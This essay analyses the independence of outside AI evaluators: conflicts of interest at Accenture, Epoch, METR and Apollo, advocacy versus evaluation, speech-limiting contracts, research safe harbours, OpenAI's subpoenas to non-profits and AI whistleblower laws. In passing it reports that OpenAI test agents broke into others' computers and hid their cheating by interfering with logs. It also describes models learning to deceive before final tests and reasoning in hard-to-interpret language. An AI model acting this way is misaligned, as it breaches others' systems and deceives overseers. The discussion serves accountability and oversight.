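NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict. When NPR asked about it, Accenture referred the reporters to the press releases, and Anthropic did not reply. The arrangement fails the letter's test on other business, and the announcements did not meet its test on disclosure. A strict separation between Faculty and Accenture's sales staff would help, but both would still belong to the same parent company.

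### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark shows why disclosure matters even when nobody has shown that a result is wrong. OpenAI funded the benchmark's development, but Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model's strong score on it. The dispute grew in January 2025, when it became widely known that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

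Tamay Besiroglu, then one of Epoch's leaders, replied on the forum LessWrong that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch would withhold some problems from OpenAI so that it could check results independently.

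The withheld problems are a better protection than the verbal agreement because they allow a comparison like SecureBio's between shared and private tasks. Outsiders have no similar way to check a verbal promise.

Epoch AI now commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, information that readers lacked in 2024. Its public list of clients may still leave out projects worth less than $30,000.

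Epoch still works for companies whose models it measures. In 2026 it carried out two more projects for OpenAI, an audit of FrontierMath's data and a tool for checking answers to open mathematical problems. In the same year it evaluated a Google DeepMind mathematics system on FrontierMath, which OpenAI, a competitor, had paid to develop. This can be fair if Epoch says which companies have seen which problems, and readers now at least know who the clients are. FrontierMath has also received money from Coefficient Giving, which paid $70,000 for improvements in March 2025, and from Schmidt Sciences, which funded a pilot of the open problems.

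### METR's disclosures

METR avoids fees, but in a disclosure that NPR quoted, it acknowledged that its work with non-public models and the free computing it receives incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

In the same disclosure, METR said it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies. It also said that some of the people directly involved in that evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. METR had recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, it said, under which it weighs the skills a project needs against the risk of bias.

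METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and discloses any that remain in the relevant assessment. These disclosures are more informative than a general claim of independence. But readers can't tell from a phrase such as "close personal relationships" whether an evaluator's friend wrote the safety case under review or has a job unrelated to it. An evaluator could protect privacy and still say whether the friend had worked on the model.

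METR's confidentiality rules also restrict criticism. Staff can point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but they can't support the criticism with what they have seen inside the company (METR, 2026). The rule protects companies' secrets and would apply whatever METR thought of a developer, so it doesn't show favouritism.

METR's published work gives some evidence that it will report uncomfortable findings, such as the serious weaknesses that one of its researchers helped find in OpenAI's monitoring. However, its study of four companies sometimes left out unflattering claims that were less certain or less relevant. This may have been good scientific caution, but a wish to keep the companies cooperating could have had the same effect, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

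Other critics care more about where METR's staff and donors come from. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 members. He points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, another organisation the paper discusses, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. He also ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR.

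These connections are real, but Bak-Coleman's case mixes two possible biases. Former colleagues at a developer might make an evaluator too lenient. Donors from effective altruism, many of whom fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, might make it too ready to find danger. Bak-Coleman uses the word "crank" for claims that AI is about to destroy humanity, so he may worry more about the second bias. Checking who owns or pays the evaluator would not reveal either one. The letter's call for differing viewpoints could help, but only if developers also chose evaluators from outside this network.

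### Testing the arrangements

The table compares four arrangements with the letter's first condition. Epoch's work on FrontierMath was not embedded evaluation, so the letter doesn't strictly apply to it, but the same questions are useful.

| Arrangement | Other significant business | Payment that depends on findings | Editorial control | Disclosure of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Yes | Unclear | Apparently limited at first | Not in the September announcements |
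| METR at Anthropic | None known, apart from free access and computing | No payment | Nearly full, with narrow redactions | Published policy and specific disclosures |
| Apollo at OpenAI | None known | Barred by Apollo's policy | Partial, with redactions and rules on using interviews | Published policy |
| Epoch's FrontierMath work for OpenAI | Other projects on the same benchmark | None known | A factor Epoch considers before taking paid work | Late at first; now on a public list |

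None of the developers in the table owns or governs its evaluator, but editorial control is a bigger problem for the embedded arrangements. On a strict reading, even METR lacks full control, because Anthropic can remove some kinds of information. A sensible exception would allow narrow redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge, since an evaluator should not be free to publish instructions for an attack or a company's designs. Some contracts are much more restrictive. According to The Indian Express, one contract seen by Reuters could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

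Anthropic and OpenAI each have agreements with several evaluators, as the second condition requires, but the companies chose those evaluators. Having several protects readers less if each one knows that the company could replace it with another.

### The case for paid work

Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates and defends the practice in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Until a better system exists, Apollo generally asks clients to pay the market rate. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it won't take separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. No one with a financial interest in a company can work on that company's evaluation.

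Evaluation work paid for by the developer can start quickly. Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture six days after promising to embed evaluators, while a pooled fund would first need members, rules and a board. Developer-funded work can also grow much larger than donations have allowed. Anthropic's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year, about 24 times what METR spent in 2024, although that ratio is a poor guide to how many evaluations the money will buy.

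Experts are scarce, so a strict independence rule that excluded everyone with a past job or a friend at a frontier developer would rule out many of the people who know how to test its models. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can also do this work. They could widen the choice of evaluators, but many would need more access and computing power than they have now.

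Long relationships also have advantages. OpenAI argues that "sustained relationships" with outside testers help the field keep up with new risks. An evaluator who returns every few months doesn't have to relearn the company's systems each time. Duflo and colleagues gave the same reason for longer assignments in complex industries.

However, evaluators have more to lose when they work with a client over a long period, and Apollo's rules don't deal with this. An evaluator can refuse any payment tied to its findings and still hope that the client will hire it again. Duflo and colleagues described the same incentive in Gujarat, where an auditor could win more work by having a reputation for leniency.

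A company could reduce this problem without waiting for a new law or fund. It could give an evaluator a single, non-renewable contract for several years, with a fixed fee and guaranteed access, and agree not to end it early because of a finding. The evaluator would have time to learn the company's systems and would not have to worry about winning a renewal. Such terms could make a specialist firm like Apollo considerably more independent, but they would do much less for Accenture because it would still be selling Claude.

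## Can the same people advise a company and campaign for change?

An evaluator who keeps control of her findings can still lose some of her freedom to talk about policy. Suppose a security engineer has published criticism of how a developer monitors its AI agents, and supports a law requiring outside audits. The developer offers her a four-month contract to test that monitoring. If she accepts, she can find out whether she was right and perhaps get the weaknesses fixed, but the contract may forbid her to tell legislators what she learned. If she refuses, she can go on campaigning, but the company can reply that she has never seen the system.

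### Four positions

The engineer could accept the contract, join an evaluator that gets access but takes no fee, work for a campaign group, or remain an independent critic.

| Position | What she can see | What she can say | What she can earn | What would discredit her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic using public evidence | Released models, published documents, leaks | Anything lawful, including demands | Often little, so she may need another job | A factual mistake, or evidence she couldn't see |
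| Evaluator with access but no company fee | Unreleased models and some internal records | Findings, subject to redactions; less about other non-public work | A salary funded by donors | Personal ties, or signs that she fears losing access |
| Paid consultant | Whatever the contract lists | Whatever the contract allows | Market rates | The fee, the hope of more work, or other business with the client |
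| Technical staff of a campaign group | The same as the critic, plus what insiders volunteer | Anything that fits the group's position | A salary, usually from donors | The donors' interests, or a conclusion that came before the evidence |

Campaigners don't need access to AI companies to reach legislators. In June 2026 Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told the Senate Banking Committee about the risks AI companies pose to the economy (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Much of the evidence on that subject is public. Advocacy groups can also sue a company, which would probably end an evaluator's relationship with it. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, asking a California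 court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

### Keeping the roles apart

METR comes closest to the view that evaluators should report evidence and leave most demands to others. In 2024 Barnes wrote that METR's top priority was the science of evaluation, and that it wanted to develop methods that governments, companies or other outsiders could use. In the same post, she denied that METR had audited GPT-4 or Claude.

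The main advantage of this approach is that people who disagree about policy can use the same facts. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he said policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". He told them that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test that led to the attack. Some found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Senators with different policy views could use this account. Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Joni Ernst wanted better safeguards but opposed a pause because she did not expect China to pause.

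But METR does some policy work. Painter also urged companies and the government to publish more about AI capabilities, safeguards and incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Between June 2023 and March 2025, METR sent US government bodies five sets of comments on AI policy. After the Hugging Face attack, it called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR is one of the few groups able to do that work, so the proposal could bring it more influence, though not fees. METR mostly campaigns for more evidence and says less about how people should act on it.

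Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI partly so that he could speak more freely, went further at the hearing. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to perhaps 10%. He also complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had allowed it just six days on site. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

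METR had already published those limits as part of its findings, and Kokotajlo, who had no access to lose, based a demand on them. This division of labour was useful, but it works only if the evaluator can describe what the company withheld. If OpenAI had made the limits confidential, Kokotajlo might not have known what to demand.

### Combining evidence and advocacy

Legislators also need to know what the evidence means, which can be hard to tell from a table of results, and the people who gathered it are often best placed to explain it. At the same hearing a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he replied. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn added that training other models to translate it would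 be a fragile solution.

Hobbhahn also recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, which would create more work for his organisation. Apollo had argued in more detail in July that a model might learn to deceive people partway through training and then stop showing this behaviour before the final tests. It asked policy specialists to explain why tests of finished models were not enough, and said it intended to assess training runs itself, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The technical argument may well be right, but legislators should also hear from experts who don't sell the service.

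OpenAI announced its agreement with Apollo less than seven weeks after the hearing, so Apollo doesn't seem to have lost its access over Hobbhahn's testimony. This is weak evidence that evaluators can campaign freely, because OpenAI had already promised more outside evaluation. An evaluator who demanded a halt to OpenAI's training runs might get a different response.

AVERI openly combines the two roles. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes a think tank that develops audit methods, runs pilot audits and advocates policies such as legal protection for auditors whose findings are unwelcome to a company. It endorsed the Illinois bill that became SB 315, which will require outside audits of the largest developers from 2028. It accepts no cash from frontier companies or their executives, although some non-executive employees of those companies have donated.

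AVERI has an interest in the Illinois law because it wants audits to become universal. But it doesn't plan to become a large-scale auditor, and Brundage warned that auditors could produce many poor audits to meet deadlines and make a profit. A firm hoping to sell as many audits as possible would be less likely to give that warning. AVERI's pilots also give it practical knowledge that legislators need, such as how to test a model without exposing the company's secrets or the evaluator's questions.

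Fathom helped draft a bill that would create the kind of licensed verifiers it promotes. Drafting bills is normal work for a policy group, and the conflict of interest would become serious only if Fathom also presented itself as a neutral judge of whether such verifiers work. Fathom also helps fund AVERI, though no single donor provides most of AVERI's money. A legislator who hears both groups support audits should not count them as fully independent sources.

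The Future of Life Institute's combination of roles is more awkward, because its index gives companies credit for supporting the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute itself organised. This probably has little effect on the grades, but the institute could easily drop the indicator, which would remove an easy reason to dismiss the index.

Audiences can also confuse the roles when evaluators and campaigners appear together. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators by Geoffrey Hinton, the institute's president Max Tegmark, and METR's Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. An evaluator at such a briefing needs to make clear which of her statements are findings and which are her own views about policy.

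These cases suggest that an evaluator can advise a company and still campaign for rules that would apply to every developer, as long as she discloses any benefit to herself. Advising a company while grading it or campaigning against it is much harder, because the company's staff would have reason to withhold information from her and its competitors would have reason to distrust her grades.

### Refusing to cooperate

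Some critics think outsiders should not work with the companies at all. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, by a writer at the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. On this view, a company should have to show that its model is safe before going ahead. When outside testing replaces that requirement, the testers have to find proof of danger, often within a few days, and the company can continue if they find none.

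The essay also argues that evaluation groups appeal to employees and donors who fear human extinction but don't want to say so publicly. If so, these groups may draw people and money away from campaigning. The security engineer might be an example if she took the contract and stopped writing.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a narrower case against relying on METR. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges adds that the proposal to embed METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight, but offers little evidence of that motive. METR's agreement the following month gave it stronger publication rights than critics might have expected, but METR's team has only six people and Anthropic still works with it by choice, so the other problems remain.

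Critics warn of "audit washing", the use of a weak or narrow check to make a company look accountable. A related term, "safety washing", covers any claim or gesture that makes a company look safer than it is. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accuses Anthropic of "tractability washing". Shapira argues that when a company so worried about AI builds it anyway, the problem looks solvable and others feel free to build it too.

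Accusations of audit washing are hard to prove because they often depend on a company's motives. It is more practical to compare what the company claims a check established with what the evaluator could examine. After AVERI's pilot with Google DeepMind, for example, Google received a confidential report, and the public learned how the method worked but got no safety score. If Google had cited the pilot as evidence that Gemini was safe, that would have been audit washing. But Google DeepMind's researchers claimed only that the company couldn't see the questions, which the pilot was designed to ensure. MINT Research notes, however, that the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code.

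OpenAI's November agreements are a more borderline case. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Sam Altman's stronger pledge. But OpenAI and its assessors published many of the terms, so readers could see how they differed from the pledge.

Kokotajlo proposes a way to test promises to slow down without judging motives. If OpenAI and Anthropic are serious, their progress towards automating AI research should slow measurably. Outsiders would need reliable figures to apply this test, and most of those figures come from the companies.

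That dependence is the main weakness of the case for refusing to cooperate. The ControlAI writer acknowledges that the group has sometimes cited evaluators' studies. Senator Hawley also benefited from outside access, though he distrusted the arrangement. In a September letter to Altman, he called the investigators of the Hugging Face attack OpenAI's "partner auditors" and complained about how little OpenAI had let them examine, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. Cooperation had not reassured him, and he opened his own investigation. If every outsider had refused to work with OpenAI, he would have had to rely much more on the company's account.

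It therefore makes sense for some groups to advise companies and for others to decline. An individual has the clearest reason to decline when the company wants to advertise her involvement but won't let her describe the limits of that involvement.

### Attacks on evaluators' neutrality

An evaluator who avoids campaigning may still face political attacks. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to shape regulation in the company's favour. The following month, Sacks argued that critics had manufactured public distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn.

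El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reported that Sacks later criticised METR over its links to Anthropic. METR therefore could not have avoided this criticism by saying less about policy.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported concerns about one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who is married to Paul Christiano, a recent addition to the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. This answers the questions about money and timing, but not Gyges's broader objection that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would generally have to withdraw.

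Painter has said METR is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", Business Standard reported. That describes whom METR wants to serve, but the public cannot formally overrule METR or replace its leaders. METR can better defend itself by publishing its methods and ties, so that people who distrust its staff can still check its work.

METR's critics in government are also inconsistent. Curi found that some White House officials considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies, while the White House favoured letting the industry police itself. If closeness to the companies is a reason to distrust METR, it is a stronger reason to distrust the companies' checks on themselves.

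### Advocacy paid for by developers

The suspicion that companies use safety campaigns for their own benefit is more reasonable when a company is funding one. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a non-partisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The $40 million total is 400 times the size of Founders Pledge's grant for polling and media work in defence of the UK's AI safety institutions.

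Anthropic (2026) said both gifts were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence the election of any candidate. This is a real limit, but if the gifts cover a group's education costs, they may free other donors' money for politics.

Anthropic used the announcement to repeat its call for compulsory independent evaluation. It also called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against competitors who copy American models. Those measures may improve national security, but they would also hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Albergotti, who covers the industry, thinks the Anthropic leaders' fears are sincere, but donors can be sincere and still benefit commercially from the policies they support.

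Other industry money supports the opposite side. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were early backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The network favours a single national framework over separate state laws. Unlike Anthropic's gifts, its money can go towards election campaigns.

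If the security engineer joined a group that depended on one of these donors, people would have reason to doubt her when she praised that donor or attacked its competitors. She should ask what share of the group's budget comes from the donor, and whether the group has ever publicly criticised that donor.

### Contract terms that limit speech

People funded by a company can still criticise it. Meta is the sole funder of the trust that pays for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content. Yet the founding member who wrote for Just Security publicly denounced Meta's retreat from content moderation. Meta chose many of the first members, but the Board now recruits its own, and its case decisions bind the company. An individual consultant has none of that protection unless she negotiates it, so the engineer should read four parts of her contract closely.

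A narrow confidentiality clause might cover security details, source code and the designs of unreleased models for a fixed period. A broad one might cover everything the adviser learns, including facts the company later makes public. She needs an exception for public information and for anything she already knew. Before starting, she should keep dated copies of her earlier research and criticism, so the company can't later claim she based them on its secrets. Even a narrow clause may make her more cautious in public, as METR's confidentiality rules do for its staff.

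A non-disparagement clause can forbid criticism even when it is true and based entirely on public information. Suppose the company publicly promises to report serious incidents within a week and then takes a month. A confidentiality clause would let the engineer point this out, but a non-disparagement clause might not. Barnes, METR's founder, signed a release containing a non-disparagement clause when she left OpenAI, whose models METR now tests. She recalls assuming that OpenAI couldn't really sue her for a true or reasonable statement, and lawyers have since told her that the agreement is unlikely to be enforceable. But even an unenforceable clause can silence someone who doesn't want to pay for a lawsuit. The engineer should refuse to sign one, since a confidentiality clause already protects the company's legitimate secrets.

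**Prior review.** A company can reasonably ask to check a report for factual errors and dangerous details, but it should have a deadline, after which the engineer can publish. A right to approve the whole text would let the company delay the report or make publication depend on a friendlier conclusion. METR's assessment of four companies is a better model, because METR gave each company a private report and kept editorial control of the public one. The engineer could likewise give the company a full list of weaknesses to fix, and publish her overall judgement without explaining how to exploit them.

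She also needs the right to describe what she couldn't examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* makes this point about embedded evaluators, and it matters just as much for a single consultant. If the company refused to show her the monitoring records for one team, she should be able to report the refusal without revealing which team it was.

An adviser's contract should let her publish her conclusions, give evidence to legislators and support laws the company opposes. If she resigns because the company ignores a serious danger, she should be able to say publicly that she left over a safety disagreement, even if she must keep the technical details secret. Otherwise the company could keep advertising her involvement after she had lost confidence in its safeguards. The company should also have to pay her for completed work, because a final payment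 that depended on her leaving quietly would give her a reason to say nothing.

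## What protects outside researchers and the employees who talk to them?

Outside researchers and the employees who talk to them depend for protection on a patchwork of company promises, general law and a few recent rules about AI. Consultants can negotiate protections before they sign a contract, but most outside researchers have only the company's own terms of service, which they accepted when they opened an account. The employees have usually signed confidentiality agreements.

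### How a company can hurt an outside researcher

The most immediate risk is an account ban. To test a chatbot's safeguards, a researcher has to ask for things that the company forbids, so to the company she may look like any other user breaking the rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, though it adds that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or refund. He lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

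A ban can also stop a researcher's other projects, since she may use the same account for all of them. Some researchers therefore wait to see what happens to the first person who tests something, or choose a milder subject. Longpre and colleagues gathered these reports from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with safety research. The reports show how bans deter people but not how often companies impose them, and they leave out anyone who gave up before starting.

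Lawsuits are a more remote risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access she has. A researcher with a valid account is fairly safe if she only types prompts, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that using permitted access for a forbidden purpose doesn't by itself break this law. Her legal risk is much higher if her prompts lead the model to open another customer's files.

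Copyright law creates a similar problem. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a company might argue that its safety filter is such a measure. Researchers petitioned for an exemption to study bias in AI models, but the Librarian of Congress, who grants these exemptions, denied the request in October 2024. OpenAI has already accused The New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to get evidence for its copyright lawsuit against the company.

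The US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a model for racism or misinformation.

Watchdogs have more reason to worry about defamation. In the United States, a company has to prove that a critic made a false statement of fact. "This safety plan is weak" is an opinion, while "the company skipped its safety test" is a factual claim. If the court treats the company as a public figure, the company must also prove that the critic knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Under English law, the critic would have to prove that the factual claim was true. A watchdog can reduce the risk by linking to the document behind each claim and asking the company for comment before publishing. California courts can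 also dismiss weak suits over statements on public issues early and make the company pay the critic's legal costs.

A company needs no legal grounds to stop sharing unreleased models with an evaluator or to ignore an application for research access. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to improve their chances of getting into its programmes, and that applicants without connections sometimes never heard back.

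### Safe harbours and flaw reporting

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules. Companies already make such promises to people who look for ordinary security holes. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make the same promise to researchers who look for any bad behaviour by a model, including behaviour the usage policy forbids people to provoke.

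Under the legal half, the company would treat the research as authorised under the computer-misuse law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any of its terms that forbid the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would state that she had acted in good faith. In return, she would test only the systems covered by the policy, avoid harming users or reading their data, and report flaws promptly. She would keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

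A company's promise not to sue good-faith researchers gives them little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" on that question. Under the proposed safe harbor, a researcher could defend her conduct in court instead.

The technical half deals with account bans. Without it, a researcher who got a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent might be safe from a lawsuit but still lose her account. Companies could let universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance and give them access through the institution's own account, which would make the institution responsible for misuse. The University of Michigan played a similar role in research on Meta's social-media data. A company unwilling to give up control over access could instead let researchers appeal bans, with published criteria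 and preferably an independent reviewer, and restore accounts it had wrongly closed.

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals would gain nothing by falsely claiming to be researchers, because the protection depends on what a person did, which a court or reviewer can check afterwards. This argument works well for lawsuits but is less convincing for bans, because a company may have minutes to decide whether to cut off someone who could be building a weapon. Vetting researchers in advance suits the most dangerous subjects better, though a company that chose the vetting bodies could leave out its critics.

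A company also can't promise immunity from prosecution. Some images are illegal to generate for any purpose, so researchers who test for them need the government's protection as well.

In March 2024, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, though it left the limits unclear. The safe harbours at Anthropic and Meta covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Of the seven companies compared, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have a process for appealing against a ban. Companies can change these policies at any time, so researchers should read the current version before they start.

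In 2025 a group that included several of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The paper proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of every kind of flaw and protect the people who send them, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. At present the finder would have to contact each developer separately, under different rules, and only some of them might offer legal protection.

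### OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profits

A safe harbour protects research, but a company can still put pressure on critics who have never tested its models, for example by subpoena. A subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony, and people can receive one without having done anything wrong. In American civil cases, a party's lawyer can usually issue a subpoena without asking a judge first.

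In early August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, one addressed to him and the other to Encode, where he is general counsel, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and OpenAI asked for any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, according to a San Francisco Standard report cited in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*.

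Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project received a nearly identical subpoena. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the subpoena demanded all his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits, according to an NBC News count that Futurism cited.

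OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or other competitors were behind its critics. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company had not sued Encode or Calvin and that sending a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard. Calvin saw the subpoenas as intimidation. Encode had worked on California's SB 53 while the legislature was considering it. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill and said it had only submitted comments about harmonising it with other standards.

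OpenAI had a fair reason to ask Encode about Musk, since Encode had sided with him on some points in court. Asking who funds a group would also have been reasonable, and Johnston said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed to know what a watchdog had said to journalists and congressional offices. The judge had let OpenAI look into Musk's attempt to buy the company, but *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that in August the court began to reconsider after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain this way.

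Johnston avoided handing over everything, at least for a time. But when he then tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said.

The demand may also have deterred sources from talking to the Midas Project. Johnston told an interviewer that OpenAI had asked for the name of every former employee his group had spoken to, and what the group had told them. A former employee who read that would hesitate to contact a watchdog, even if no court ever enforced the request.

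### Which employees the law protects

Outsiders need employees to tell them where to look. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. This account comes from a letter by members of Congress that cites The New York Times, as described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

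Employees who speak up can lose their jobs, their shares or both. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That summer a group of whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's staff agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024).

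Ordinary whistleblower law would have done little for Kokotajlo, because it mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the dangers he and others feared weren't yet illegal. Newer laws and proposals try to address this gap.

| Law | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom | Status |
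|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem | In force since January 2026 |
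| EU AI Act with the EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer's reporting channel or a public authority; the public only under certain conditions | Combined since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies | Security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or people with authority inside the company | A bill, still pending on 5 November 2026 |

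SB 53 goes beyond ordinary whistleblower law by protecting employees who report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no rule. The danger must be on the scale of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also give covered staff an anonymous way to report such dangers internally, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them. These protections don't cover contractors or staff who don't work on safety risks. An accountant who found a hidden test report would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected lawbreaking.

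The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee must first show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. This matters because motives are hard to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note how hard it would be for anyone to prove retaliation.

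The EU rules protect the widest range of people, possibly including an outside tester who works under contract. They are also the only rules in the table that can protect someone who goes public, either because an authority failed to act within the time limit, usually three months, or because she reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. But the rules only cover reports of breaches of EU law, and they may not help an employee in San Francisco whose contract is under Californian law.

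The federal bill would cover contractors across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support and tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A single senator can stop a bill under that procedure. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

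### Conversations with an evaluator

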